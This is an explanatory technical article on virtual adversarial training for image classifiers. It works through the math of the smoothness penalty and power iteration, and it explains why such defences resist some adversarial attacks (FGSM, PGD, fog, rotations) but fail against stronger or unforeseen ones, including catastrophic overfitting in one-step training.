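# Why virtual adversarial training resists some attacks and fails against new ones

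## Adversarial attacks, smoothness and four kinds of new attack

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) trains a classifier with a penalty for changing its predictions when its input changes slightly. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) proposed it in *Virtual Adversarial Training* as a way to improve accuracy with few labelled examples. Other researchers later used the same penalty, usually in a stronger form, to protect classifiers from adversarial attacks, which are small input changes chosen to cause errors. The resulting models often resist the attacks their designers anticipated but fail against new ones. Why they fail depends a good deal on what is new about the attack.

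An image classifier is usually a neural network that takes a picture and assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list. The picture is represented as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour of each pixel. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, so it is a point x with 3,072 coordinates. The output is the predicted distribution p(y|x), which consists of ten non-negative numbers that add up to one. The model's answer is the class with the largest number. Two other collections come up often, MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (larger photographs in many more classes).

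An adversarial example is an input that a model gets wrong even though it is very close to one the model classifies correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the pixel values in a photograph by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and this changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. On MNIST they allowed a change of 0.25 per pixel, and one network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Their explanation is that networks add up weighted inputs, so many small changes can add up to a large one. If there are n inputs with weights of average size m, and each input moves by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum moves by εmn. Since n runs into the thousands, the sum can move a lot even when ε is too small to see.

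### Measuring a change

The perturbation set is the collection of changed inputs an attacker may use, and it defines which inputs count as "close" to the original. It is most often a norm ball, which contains every input within some distance ε of the original. Three distances are common. Suppose an attacker changes the pixels of a four-pixel picture by 0.1, −0.1, 0 and 0.2. The L1 distance is the sum of the sizes of the changes, 0.4. The L2 distance is the straight-line length, the square root of 0.06, or about 0.24. The L-infinity distance is the size of the largest single change, 0.2.

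The standard choice on CIFAR-10 is an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255, about 0.031. An attacker may alter all 3,072 numbers in the picture, but none by more than that. Changing every number by the maximum moves the picture by about 1.7 in L2 and about 96 in L1, so the same change can look small on one measure and large on another. The ball stands in for a vaguer idea, "changes after which the picture still shows the same thing", but does not match it very well.

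The change in the output needs a measure too. VAT and its relatives mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the prediction p on the original input and the prediction q on the changed one:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Take two classes, cat and dog. The model gives the original picture 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog, and gives the changed picture 0.6 and 0.4. Then

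$$\mathrm{KL}=0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4}\approx 0.365-0.139=0.226$$

Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. The order matters: with p and q swapped, the result is about 0.311.

In this example, the model classifies the picture as "cat" both times, but the divergence is already positive, so penalising it discourages drift before any error occurs. The penalty can be used on unlabelled pictures because the sum doesn't include the true label. But if the picture actually shows a dog, the divergence is still 0.226, and the penalty would discourage a change from the wrong answer just as strongly.

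### Attacks, and training against them

Adversarial training means training on the worst changes one can find. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, S for the allowed changes, and L for the loss, which is high when the model gives the true class y a low probability. For each training picture, the inner maximisation finds the allowed change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed picture. The search has to start again after each adjustment because new weights have new weak spots. VAT has the same two levels but uses the divergence between predictions instead of the loss.

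Searching for damaging changes to train on works much better than adding random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits with random noise of the same size as their attack, and those networks still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the attacked digits, depending on the type of noise. Training with adversarial examples cut the error from 89.4% to 17.9%. Random changes mostly cancel out, so they seldom point in the direction that causes errors.

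For a large network the exact worst change is out of reach, and every practical attack is an approximation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same 2014 paper, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture and moves every number by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method takes one step, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that it was designed for speed, not to find the best possible change. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same sort, usually from a random starting point, and moves the picture back into the ball of allowed changes whenever a step takes it outside. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around individual pictures and found that the final losses were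 close together. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

AutoAttack is a standard suite of four attacks with fixed settings, introduced by Croce and Hein (2020) in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically. The third, FAB, uses gradients to search for the smallest change that leads to a wrong answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and needs only the model's outputs. A picture counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published models that had no built-in randomness. Of these, 48 scored lower than their original papers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack is still a popular benchmark, according to *Reducing information dependency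 does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

The scores in question are robust accuracies. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack, and it can only err on the flattering side. Say an attack breaks 40 pictures out of 100. Each of the 40 is a proven error. The other 60 are pictures on which one particular search came back empty, and a better search may break 15 of them tomorrow without any change to the model. So 60% is an upper bound on the share that no allowed change can break. To find that share itself, one would have to rule out every point in every ball, which *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) describes as computationally intractable in general. (Some training methods do come with proofs for a portion of the test pictures.)

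Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, called the gap between true risk and measured risk "obscurity" and warned that designers may end up increasing a model's obscurity instead of its robustness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, observed that an attacker needs only one success, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, wrote that other researchers quickly showed most papers proposing defences to be incorrect.

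### The claim that a smooth model is a robust one

If a model's predictions barely change anywhere in the ball around a picture, no change to the picture inside the ball can flip the model's answer. This seems to imply that a model that is smooth around its data is robust. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) write in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* that robustness "depends on the smoothness of the classifier around natural images".

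They supported this with figures from the CIFAR-10 model that Mądry's group trained, which classifies 87% of clean pictures correctly and 46% under attack. Ordinary mistakes account for 13 points of the error, and answers that change under attack account for another 41. Instability is therefore the bigger problem, and measuring it requires no labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, independently arrived at much the same split between stability and accuracy.

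Miyato and colleagues believed that the outputs of natural systems tend to vary smoothly with their inputs, so a smooth model should make fewer mistakes on ordinary test data. Because their aim was accuracy, they used a quick approximation of the worst change to an input. In 2019, Uesato and colleagues adapted VAT for security work by keeping its KL penalty and replacing the approximation with PGD. TRADES, which other researchers developed for labelled data, has a very similar objective. Results about "VAT-style" robustness therefore often concern one of these stronger methods. VAT itself is still used to improve accuracy. For example, *CPDA* (2026) adds it to a method for adapting time-series classifiers to new, unlabelled data.

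Researchers are still testing the link between smoothness and robustness. *TASER* (2026) introduces another smoothness regulariser, a training penalty on how much a model's outputs change when its inputs change slightly. On CIFAR-10, without data augmentation (the usual random flips and crops of training pictures), adding TASER to several kinds of adversarial training raised the average of two robust accuracies, one of them measured under AutoAttack, by 6.32 points. In a separate test with TRADES and the full set of augmentations, the same penalty lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 8.7 points. The effect of extra smoothing on robustness evidently varies between models.

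### Four ways for an attack to be new

The simplest kind of new attack searches the same ball more thoroughly. Mądry and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 model above with three attacks, keeping the weights and the ball the same. They report an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, which takes one step, 50.0% under the seven-step PGD used in training, and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. So for at least 10% of the pictures, the ball contained an error that FGSM missed. This kind of failure doesn't contradict the claim about smoothness, because the model was never as smooth as its FGSM score suggested.

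More attack steps do little good if the gradients point the wrong way. A model shows gradient masking when its gradients fail to lead an attack to errors that exist. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences at a leading 2018 conference relied on a form of it. An attack that needs no gradients may succeed against such a model. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 defence with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. Their gradient attack with the usual loss reduced accuracy to 39.99%. FAB, which also follows gradients, left it at 79.28%, the same as on clean pictures. Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs, reduced it to 20.44%. An attacker who has the gradients can always ignore them, so when a search without them does much better, something is wrong with the gradients.

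The distinction between masking and insufficient search effort is not sharp, because in both cases the errors lie inside the original ball. They differ in why the earlier search failed and, in practice, in whether running it for longer would have helped.

An attacker can also make changes larger than those the model was trained to resist. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) defines an unforeseen attack as one that the defence's designer did not know about and that does not change the true label. One such attack adds artificial fog to a photograph and adjusts the fog's pattern until the classifier makes a mistake. A person can still see that a foggy photograph of a dog shows a dog, but it can be far from the original in L-infinity distance. The paper scores models on a scale where 100 means doing as well as models trained against the attack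 in question. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a model trained against L-infinity changes scored 88.1 against L-infinity attacks and 31.8 on average against fog and five other unforeseen attacks. An ordinary model scored 7.3 and 14.0, so a little protection carried over to the unforeseen attacks. OpenAI's plain-language account of the project, also titled *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), mentions fake eyeglasses and stickers as attacks of this kind.

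When an attack uses a new perturbation set, the model may be smooth everywhere its designers asked it to be, but the attack falls outside that region. A new perturbation set can also create a new search problem. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated CIFAR-10 pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels, which cut an ordinary model's accuracy from 93% to 3%. They searched a grid of rotations and shifts because they had found gradient steps unreliable for this sort of change.

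In all these cases the model's answer changes when it should have stayed the same, but a model can also fail by keeping its answer when the correct one has changed. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced this idea. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example in which altering 20 pixels of a handwritten 3 makes people read it as a 5, while overly smooth models still answer 3.

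They then tested an MNIST model with proven robustness. For 87% of test digits, its answer provably matches the original label under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand, within that limit, so that each seemed to become a different digit, and 40 people labelled the results. The model's answers matched theirs on 12% of the edited digits. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the model's answer will stay the same, and on these digits the answer should change. A limit of 0.4 is very generous, and the group chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which anyone had trained models to withstand changes of that size. But a longer search or better gradients would not have exposed the problem, since the model scores well on every test of smoothness. Tests on unforeseen attacks would miss it too, because the definition that Kang and colleagues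 use includes only changes that preserve the true class.

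## How virtual adversarial training finds and penalises a perturbation

VAT adds a penalty to the loss for every training input, labelled or not. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues introduced the method in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015). The formulas below follow their longer 2017 paper.

### The objective

Training minimises

$$\ell(\mathcal{D}_l,\theta)+\alpha\,\frac{1}{N_l+N_{ul}}\sum_{x}\mathrm{LDS}(x,\theta)$$

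Here ℓ is the ordinary loss on the labelled data, which is large when the model gives the correct labels low probabilities. The sum runs over all N_l labelled and N_ul unlabelled inputs, and α sets the weight of the penalty. LDS stands for local distributional smoothness:

$$\mathrm{LDS}(x,\theta)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x,\hat\theta)\,\|\,p(y|x+r_{\mathrm{vadv}},\theta)\big)$$

$$r_{\mathrm{vadv}}=\arg\max_{\|r\|_2\le\epsilon}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x,\hat\theta)\,\|\,p(y|x+r,\hat\theta)\big)$$

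The second formula describes the search. Among all changes r with an L2 length of at most ε, it picks the one that moves the prediction furthest in KL divergence. The first formula measures how far the prediction then moves. Despite the name, a high LDS means that the model is not smooth. (The 2015 version had a minus sign in front, and training maximised it.)

VAT replaces the true label used in ordinary adversarial training with the model's own prediction on the clean input, the "virtual" label that gives the method its name. Miyato and colleagues argue that this prediction should be close to the truth when there are many labelled examples. That only partly justifies the substitution, because VAT is attractive mainly for working with few labelled examples.

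The hat on θ marks the current weights, which VAT treats as constants when it computes an update. Each update therefore pulls the prediction on the changed input towards the clean prediction, not the reverse. VAT also treats the perturbation as a constant, although it depends on the weights. Miyato and colleagues tried to account for that dependence in 2015, but the extra derivative was so volatile that the penalty stopped working properly. Holding the clean prediction constant improved test accuracy further, but this benefit seems to depend on the task. Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, adapted VAT's search to networks that generate images. He found that a constant clean output was important for classification with few labels, but that letting both outputs move worked better when training the critic, the network that scores the generated images.

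A toy experiment in the 2017 paper illustrates how the penalty spreads information from a few labels. It used a small network and a dataset of 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane. Early in training, the network's decision boundary (the line where its answer switches) cut through clusters of points, so neighbouring points got different answers and LDS was high there. Training then pushed the boundary out of the clusters, which encouraged the network to give all the points in a cluster the same label.

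*Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2019) proves that, among the classifiers most stable under small changes to the input, the one with the fewest errors on the labelled points quickly approaches the best possible classifier as labels are added. The proof assumes that the true classes meet where data is sparse. It also uses an idealised measure of stability, and VAT's penalty is a differentiable substitute for that measure.

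### Why the first gradient is zero

The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient, because the loss on the true label usually slopes in some direction at the clean input. VAT's divergence has no slope there. Write D(r) for the divergence between the predictions at x and at x + r, and p_i for the probability of class i:

$$D(r)=\sum_i p_i(x)\big[\ln p_i(x)-\ln p_i(x+r)\big]$$

D is zero when r = 0, since the two predictions are then the same, and it can never be negative. So r = 0 is the bottom of a valley. The algebra confirms it:

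$$\nabla_r D\big|_{r=0}=-\sum_i p_i\,\frac{\nabla p_i}{p_i}=-\nabla\sum_i p_i=-\nabla 1=0$$

The class probabilities always sum to one, so their changes cancel and have no first-order effect on D. The gradient of D at the clean input is therefore zero and can't be used to choose a direction for the perturbation.

The next thing to look at is curvature, meaning how steeply the valley rises in each direction. Differentiating −ln p_i twice gives two terms, and the first of them drops out of the weighted sum because the probabilities add up to one. What remains is

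$$D(r)\approx\tfrac12\,r^{T}Hr,\qquad H=\sum_i p_i\,(\nabla\ln p_i)(\nabla\ln p_i)^{T}$$

H is the Hessian of D, the matrix of its second derivatives at r = 0, and is known in statistics as the Fisher information. *Understanding Regularization by Virtual Adversarial Training, Ladder Networks and Others* (Abbas, Kivinen and Raiko, 2016) points out the connection to VAT, and *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the full derivation. Although H describes the curvature of the divergence, it depends only on the model's predictions and first derivatives at x. Two models that share these therefore have the same H, however differently they behave a little further from x.

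Finding the worst r is now a standard problem. H is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so the input space has a set of perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, … with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. Each eigenvalue is the curvature along its direction. If r has components a₁, a₂, … along these directions, then

$$r^{T}Hr=\lambda_1a_1^2+\lambda_2a_2^2+\dots\ \le\ \lambda_1\,(a_1^2+a_2^2+\dots)\ \le\ \lambda_1\epsilon^2$$

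A step of length ε along the top eigenvector u₁ reaches the upper limit, so it is the worst small change.

### Power iteration

For a CIFAR-10 picture, H has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, or about 9.4 million entries. The number of operations needed to compute its eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of inputs, or roughly 29 billion per picture per update. VAT avoids this with power iteration, which finds a top eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix.

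The method starts with a random direction d and repeatedly multiplies it by H. Each multiplication scales the component of d along u₁ by λ₁, the component along u₂ by λ₂, and so on. If λ₁ is 10, λ₂ is 1 and the two components start out equal, their ratio is 10 to 1 after one multiplication and 100 to 1 after two. Rescaling d to length 1 each time keeps the numbers manageable. The method fails only if the initial d is exactly perpendicular to u₁.

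There is also no need to build H. The product Hd is the rate at which the gradient of D changes along d, and the gradient at r = 0 is already known to be zero. So it is enough to take one gradient a tiny distance ξ away:

$$Hd\approx\frac{\nabla_rD\big|_{r=\xi d}-0}{\xi}$$

The division by ξ makes no difference because VAT rescales the result. With one round of power iteration (K = 1), the procedure for an input x is as follows.

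1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Compute the model's predictions at x and at x + ξd, with ξ = 10⁻⁶, and take the gradient g of the divergence between them with respect to the change in the input.
3. Set the perturbation to r = εg/‖g‖₂. (The pseudocode in the 2017 paper leaves out the factor ε here, but the derivation includes it.)
4. Compute the actual divergence between the predictions at x and x + r, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
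5. Average that gradient over the batch, multiply it by α, add the gradient of the ordinary loss, and update the weights.

This takes K + 2 backward passes through the network per update, so three when K = 1, compared with one for ordinary training.

A random direction d has little overlap with u₁, typically about 1/√3,072, or 0.018. A single multiplication by H can bring it much closer to u₁ because H has low rank. Zhang and colleagues note that the rank is at most the number of classes, so on CIFAR-10 no more than ten of the 3,072 eigenvalues are above zero. The first multiplication removes d's components in all the other directions and leaves a mixture of at most ten eigenvectors, weighted towards those with large eigenvalues.

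The mixture is better when λ₁ is much larger than λ₂. Miyato and colleagues concluded that the ratio λ₁/λ₂ was very large in their experiments, because iterations beyond the first hardly raised the divergence they found or improved accuracy. They warned that other datasets and models might need more than one iteration. If λ₂ is nearly as large as λ₁, one iteration returns a blend of the two directions that changes with the random start.

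*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) skips the iteration by using the low rank of H to get the top eigenvector from a small matrix with one row and one column per class. This requires a separate input gradient for every class, which is practical with ten classes but less so with a thousand. Even the exact eigenvector is only the worst direction under the second-order approximation, so computing it more accurately doesn't reduce the error in the approximation itself.

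### What the penalty amounts to

Putting the worst r back into the approximation gives the size of the penalty for a small radius:

$$\max_{\|r\|_2\le\epsilon}D(r)\approx\tfrac12\,\epsilon^2\lambda_1$$

For small ε, VAT adds ½αε² times the average top eigenvalue to the loss. Doubling ε therefore has the same effect as quadrupling α, so Miyato and colleagues could fix α at 1 and tune only ε.

The formula describes VAT well at small radii, but the radii that worked best were not always small. On CIFAR-10, images perturbed at the best ε were "on the verge of total corruption", according to the 2017 paper. Zhang and colleagues show that the error of the second-order approximation can grow with the cube of the perturbation's length, so ½ε²λ₁ may be far off at such distances. VAT doesn't use this number in training, since step 4 computes the real divergence, but it still relies on the approximation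 to choose the perturbation's direction.

### Comparison with random noise

Leaving out the power iteration gives what Miyato and colleagues call random perturbation training. It applies the same penalty to a random change of length ε. For small changes, its average over all directions in an input space with n dimensions is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[D(r)]\approx\tfrac12\,\epsilon^2\,\frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_n}{n}$$

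Random noise thus penalises the sum of the eigenvalues, while VAT penalises only the largest. Suppose one model has eigenvalues 6 and 0 at some input and another has 3 and 3. Random noise penalises both models equally, but VAT penalises the first twice as heavily because all of that model's sensitivity is in one direction.

The division by n matters a lot for images. With at most ten non-zero eigenvalues in 3,072 dimensions, the average penalty from random noise is at least 307 times smaller than the worst-case penalty. A larger radius or a larger α can compensate for this. In their MNIST experiments, Miyato and colleagues searched radii from 1 to 50 for random noise and from 0.05 to 5 for VAT.

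VAT improves accuracy more than random noise does. With all 60,000 MNIST labels, the test error was 1.11% without either penalty, 0.84% with random noise and 0.64% with VAT. With 100 labels, the gap was much wider, at 6.81% for random noise and 1.36% for VAT. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the error was 18.56% with random noise and 14.87% with VAT.

There are two plausible reasons for the gap. Random directions differ from one update to the next, which makes the training signal noisier, and averaging over directions might be a worse goal than taking the maximum. To separate these explanations, the group trained with random noise on MNIST using its best value of α, which was 7, and averaged the gradients from nine random perturbations per update. The averaging reduced the noise in the training signal to about VAT's level early in training. Random noise still did worse than VAT with one perturbation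 and α = 1, which suggests that taking the maximum is what matters, at least for accuracy on MNIST.

### A logistic example

Logistic regression with two inputs is simple enough to work through by hand. It computes the logit z = w·x and gives class 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In this example, the weights are w = (3, 4), a vector of length 5, and the perturbation radius is 0.1.

For this model H = p(1 − p)wwᵀ. Its top eigenvector is w/5 = (0.6, 0.8), with eigenvalue 25p(1 − p). The other eigenvalue is zero, so power iteration needs only one step. At the point x = (0, 0), where the model is undecided (z = 0, p = 0.5), H has rows (2.25, 3) and (3, 4). Starting from d = (1, 0), the product Hd is (2.25, 3), which points exactly along (0.6, 0.8). The perturbation is (0.06, 0.08), and it raises the logit by 3 × 0.06 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.5.

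Miyato and colleagues gave the penalty for this model in their 2015 paper (with the minus sign mentioned above):

$$\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,\epsilon^2\|w\|_2^2$$

At the point (0, 1) the logit is 4 and p is 0.982. The table compares the two points and gives the exact divergence for a step in each direction along the eigenvector.

| Point | Logit | p(1 − p) | Approximate penalty | Exact, towards the boundary | Exact, away from it |
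|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.031 (on the boundary) | 0.031 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 0.0177 | 0.0022 | 0.0026 | 0.0019 |

Both rows have the same weights and the same change in the logit, 0.5 up or down, but the penalty is about 14 times smaller at the second point. This is because VAT measures changes in probabilities, and a given change in the logit barely changes p when p is close to 0 or 1. Models with more classes behave similarly. Zhang and colleagues prove that λ₁ is at most 2 max p_k(1 − p_k) times the squared sensitivity of the logits, though the statement in their main text omits the factor of 2 that appears in their proof.

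They interpret high confidence as a sign of a stable and robust region. The example suggests some caution, because confidence can rise without making the model harder to attack. If both weights are multiplied by ten, to (30, 40), the decision boundary stays 0.8 away from the point (0, 1), so an attacker needs a change of the same length as before. But the logit at that point rises to 40, and the approximate penalty falls below 10⁻¹⁶. The model has become "smoother" at (0, 1) only by becoming more confident. The penalty rises near the boundary, but its average can still fall if few training points lie there.

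Some versions of VAT encourage this confidence directly. For their best results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), Miyato and colleagues also penalised uncertain predictions, which cut the error on CIFAR-10 from 14.18% to 13.15% in one comparison. But this second penalty makes a low smoothness penalty harder to interpret as evidence of robustness, and extreme confidence can also shrink the gradients that some attacks follow almost to zero.

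The last two columns of the table illustrate another problem, which Kim and colleagues noticed. If u₁ is a top eigenvector then so is −u₁, and the second-order approximation has the same value for both. VAT picks whichever sign is closer to its random starting direction. But Kim and colleagues prove that in logistic regression, the truly worst small change always moves towards the decision boundary.

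The wrong sign makes little difference at radius 0.1 but a large one at radius 1. From the point (0, 1) with the original weights, a step towards the boundary takes the logit from 4 to −1, which flips the answer and gives a divergence of 1.21. A step the other way takes the logit to 9 and gives a divergence of only 0.07. Each sign is equally likely, so half the time VAT would step away from the boundary, where there is almost nothing to correct. VAT draws a new direction at every update, so it will step both ways during training, but Kim and colleagues suggest computing the divergence for both signs and keeping the larger.

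### What goes unchecked

VAT's penalty directly affects the model only at the training inputs and at one point near each of them. Miyato and colleagues acknowledged in 2015 that the method takes no account of how the inputs are distributed. If the penalty pushes the decision boundary into regions with little data, as intended, the boundary lies where training rarely tests the model, and an attacker can reach it if it is close enough to a test picture. *Regularization with Latent Space Virtual Adversarial Training* (2020) objects that VAT's examples are only a very small shift from the original, which makes it harder to find more damaging ones. It proposes searching instead in a latent space, where each point is a compressed description of a picture.

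Even inside the ball, each update penalises the divergence along only one direction. Lowering the divergence along u₁ doesn't necessarily lower it along u₂, although u₂ may become the top eigenvector later and be penalised then. A more serious gap is that H depends only on the model's slopes at x. The networks in these experiments use ReLU units, which switch on when their input is positive, so the logits are piecewise linear (setting aside some details of training). H describes only the piece that contains x. If a step of length ε in some other direction crosses into a steeper piece and changes the prediction, H doesn't reflect this, and running more power iterations wouldn't help.

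Miyato and colleagues tested robustness on CIFAR-10, where a VAT-trained network made far fewer mistakes than an ordinary one on perturbed pictures that people could still recognise. But the perturbations came from the same approximate search that VAT uses in training, so the test was unlikely to reveal errors that this search tends to miss. The search was also never meant as a strong attack. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library of attacks and defences, includes it but says its purpose is to make a trained model smoother, not to cause misclassification.

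Changes longer than ε are outside the ball, including most rotations, fog and other changes that alter many pixels a lot. The ball also may not be round in pixel space. Miyato and colleagues first whitened their CIFAR-10 pictures, using a linear transformation that evens out the variation in different directions. An L2 ball around a whitened picture becomes an ellipsoid in pixel space, longer in some directions than in others, so a radius from those experiments doesn't imply protection against all pixel changes of the same size.

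The penalty does not depend on whether the prediction is right. Correctly labelled neighbours can sometimes pull a misclassified picture to the right answer, as in the toy experiment with 8 labels. Without such neighbours, training lowers the penalty by making the mistake more stable.

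## What happens when the attacker searches harder in the same region

VAT usually uses one gradient per picture to look for a damaging change. An attacker can use hundreds on the same picture while staying within the same region. VAT's protection holds up only if its quick search came close to finding the most damaging change in that region.

### The original robustness test

Miyato and colleagues tested robustness on CIFAR-10 by making two virtual adversarial examples from each picture, one aimed at the VAT network and one at the ordinary network, and having both networks classify both. Perturbations of length 0.1 were practically invisible. The VAT network had its large advantage at a length of about 1, where people could barely recognise the pictures. With still larger perturbations, the VAT network changed its answers, while the ordinary network often kept the original label for pictures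 damaged beyond recognition. Miyato and colleagues considered the VAT network's behaviour more natural.

Neither set of examples was a hard test for the VAT network. The examples aimed at it came from the same search used in its training. The others targeted a different network's weak spots, so they would fool the VAT network only if it shared those weak spots.

The group justifies using only one power iteration by its effect on accuracy, not robustness. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, the test error on clean images was 14.18% with one iteration, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. The divergence levelled off after the first iteration, but it was measured using the same search whose quality is in question.

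Unlike extra PGD steps, extra power iterations only improve the estimate of the steepest direction at the original picture. They give no information about how the network behaves partway along the jump of length ε. PGD takes a new gradient after each step, so a second PGD step could help the search a lot even if a second power iteration doesn't help at all.

### One step against seven

Zhai and colleagues varied the number of PGD steps in a method they describe as a generalised version of VAT. They kept the labels of 5,000 or 10,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures and hid the rest. Changes to the pictures were limited to an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255. On labelled pictures they used ordinary adversarial training. On unlabelled pictures they took the model's current top class as the label, searched for the change that most increased the loss for that label, and trained on the changed picture.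 The table compares their one-step models, their seven-step models, and models trained with PGD on the labelled pictures alone.

| Labels | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under seven-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Labelled pictures only, PGD | 60.57% | 30.54% |
| 5,000 | All pictures, seven steps | 60.46% | 33.54% |
| 5,000 | All pictures, one step | 67.14% | 0.12% |
| 10,000 | Labelled pictures only, PGD | 73.79% | 37.48% |
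| 10,000 | All pictures, seven steps | 73.35% | 42.48% |
| 10,000 | All pictures, one step | 78.64% | 2.27% |

The one-step models are the most accurate on clean pictures but almost useless under the seven-step attack, which isn't strong by current standards. They did just as badly on their own training pictures, with accuracies of 0.13% and 2.22% under attack. Training had therefore left errors in the balls it was supposed to clear around those pictures, rather than producing robustness that failed to carry over to new ones.

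Zhai and colleagues call the one-step method almost equivalent to the original VAT, but VAT uses an L2 ball and compares full distributions, while the one-step method uses an L-infinity ball and a single "hard" label. The hard-label loss normally has a slope at the clean picture, so the search doesn't need power iteration. VAT also trains on clean labelled pictures with their true labels, while the one-step method attacks those pictures too. Because of these differences, the result gives reason to doubt VAT's robustness but doesn't measure it directly.

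The one-step models may also have trained on much smaller changes than they faced in the test. The paper gives a step size of 2/255 for the seven-step runs but none for the one-step runs. If the one-step runs also used 2/255, their single step from the clean picture covered only a quarter of the radius, and the comparison reflects distance as well as search effort. If they used the full 8/255, the near-zero scores look like a well-known failure of one-step training.

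### Catastrophic overfitting

A model trained against a one-step attack can become robust to PGD and then lose all of that robustness within one epoch (one pass through the training data), while still resisting the one-step attack. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. They trained CIFAR-10 models to resist perturbations within a radius of 8/255 and attacked them with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starting points.

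| Training search | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the clean picture | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

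(After each step, the method moves any value that has left the ball back to its edge, so steps larger than 8/255 are possible.)

One-step training is appealing because it is fast. The one-step run at 10/255 took 12 minutes, while the seven-step run took 69. In this table, one-step training with a random start trails PGD training by more than four points, although Wong and colleagues concluded that it is as effective.

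In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020), the collapse came at around epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the one-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 1.05 times the loss under the one-step attack, so the one-step attack had been a good approximation to PGD. Someone who tested only with the one-step attack would have thought the model's robustness had doubled.

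Suppose, for example, that the extra loss along the gradient direction is 4t(1 − t), where t is the distance from the picture as a fraction of ε. The loss rises steeply at t = 0, so the one-step attack follows the gradient and moves to t = 1, where the extra loss is back to zero. PGD with steps of a quarter of ε reaches the peak at t = 0.5 after two steps and stays there, with an extra loss of 1. Training on the one-step attack doesn't correct this, because that attack finds no extra loss. It can even make the problem worse, since bending the loss into this shape lowers the one-step loss without removing the errors at smaller distances.

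Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this bending with gradient alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at a picture and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it. If the loss is linear throughout the ball, the alignment is 1 and one step finds the exact worst change. The alignment dropped dramatically during the collapse. They reproduced the problem in a network with one convolutional layer and a few filters, so it doesn't require a deep network. Their remedy, GradAlign, penalizes low alignment, which prevented the collapse and brought one-step training close to ten-step PGD.

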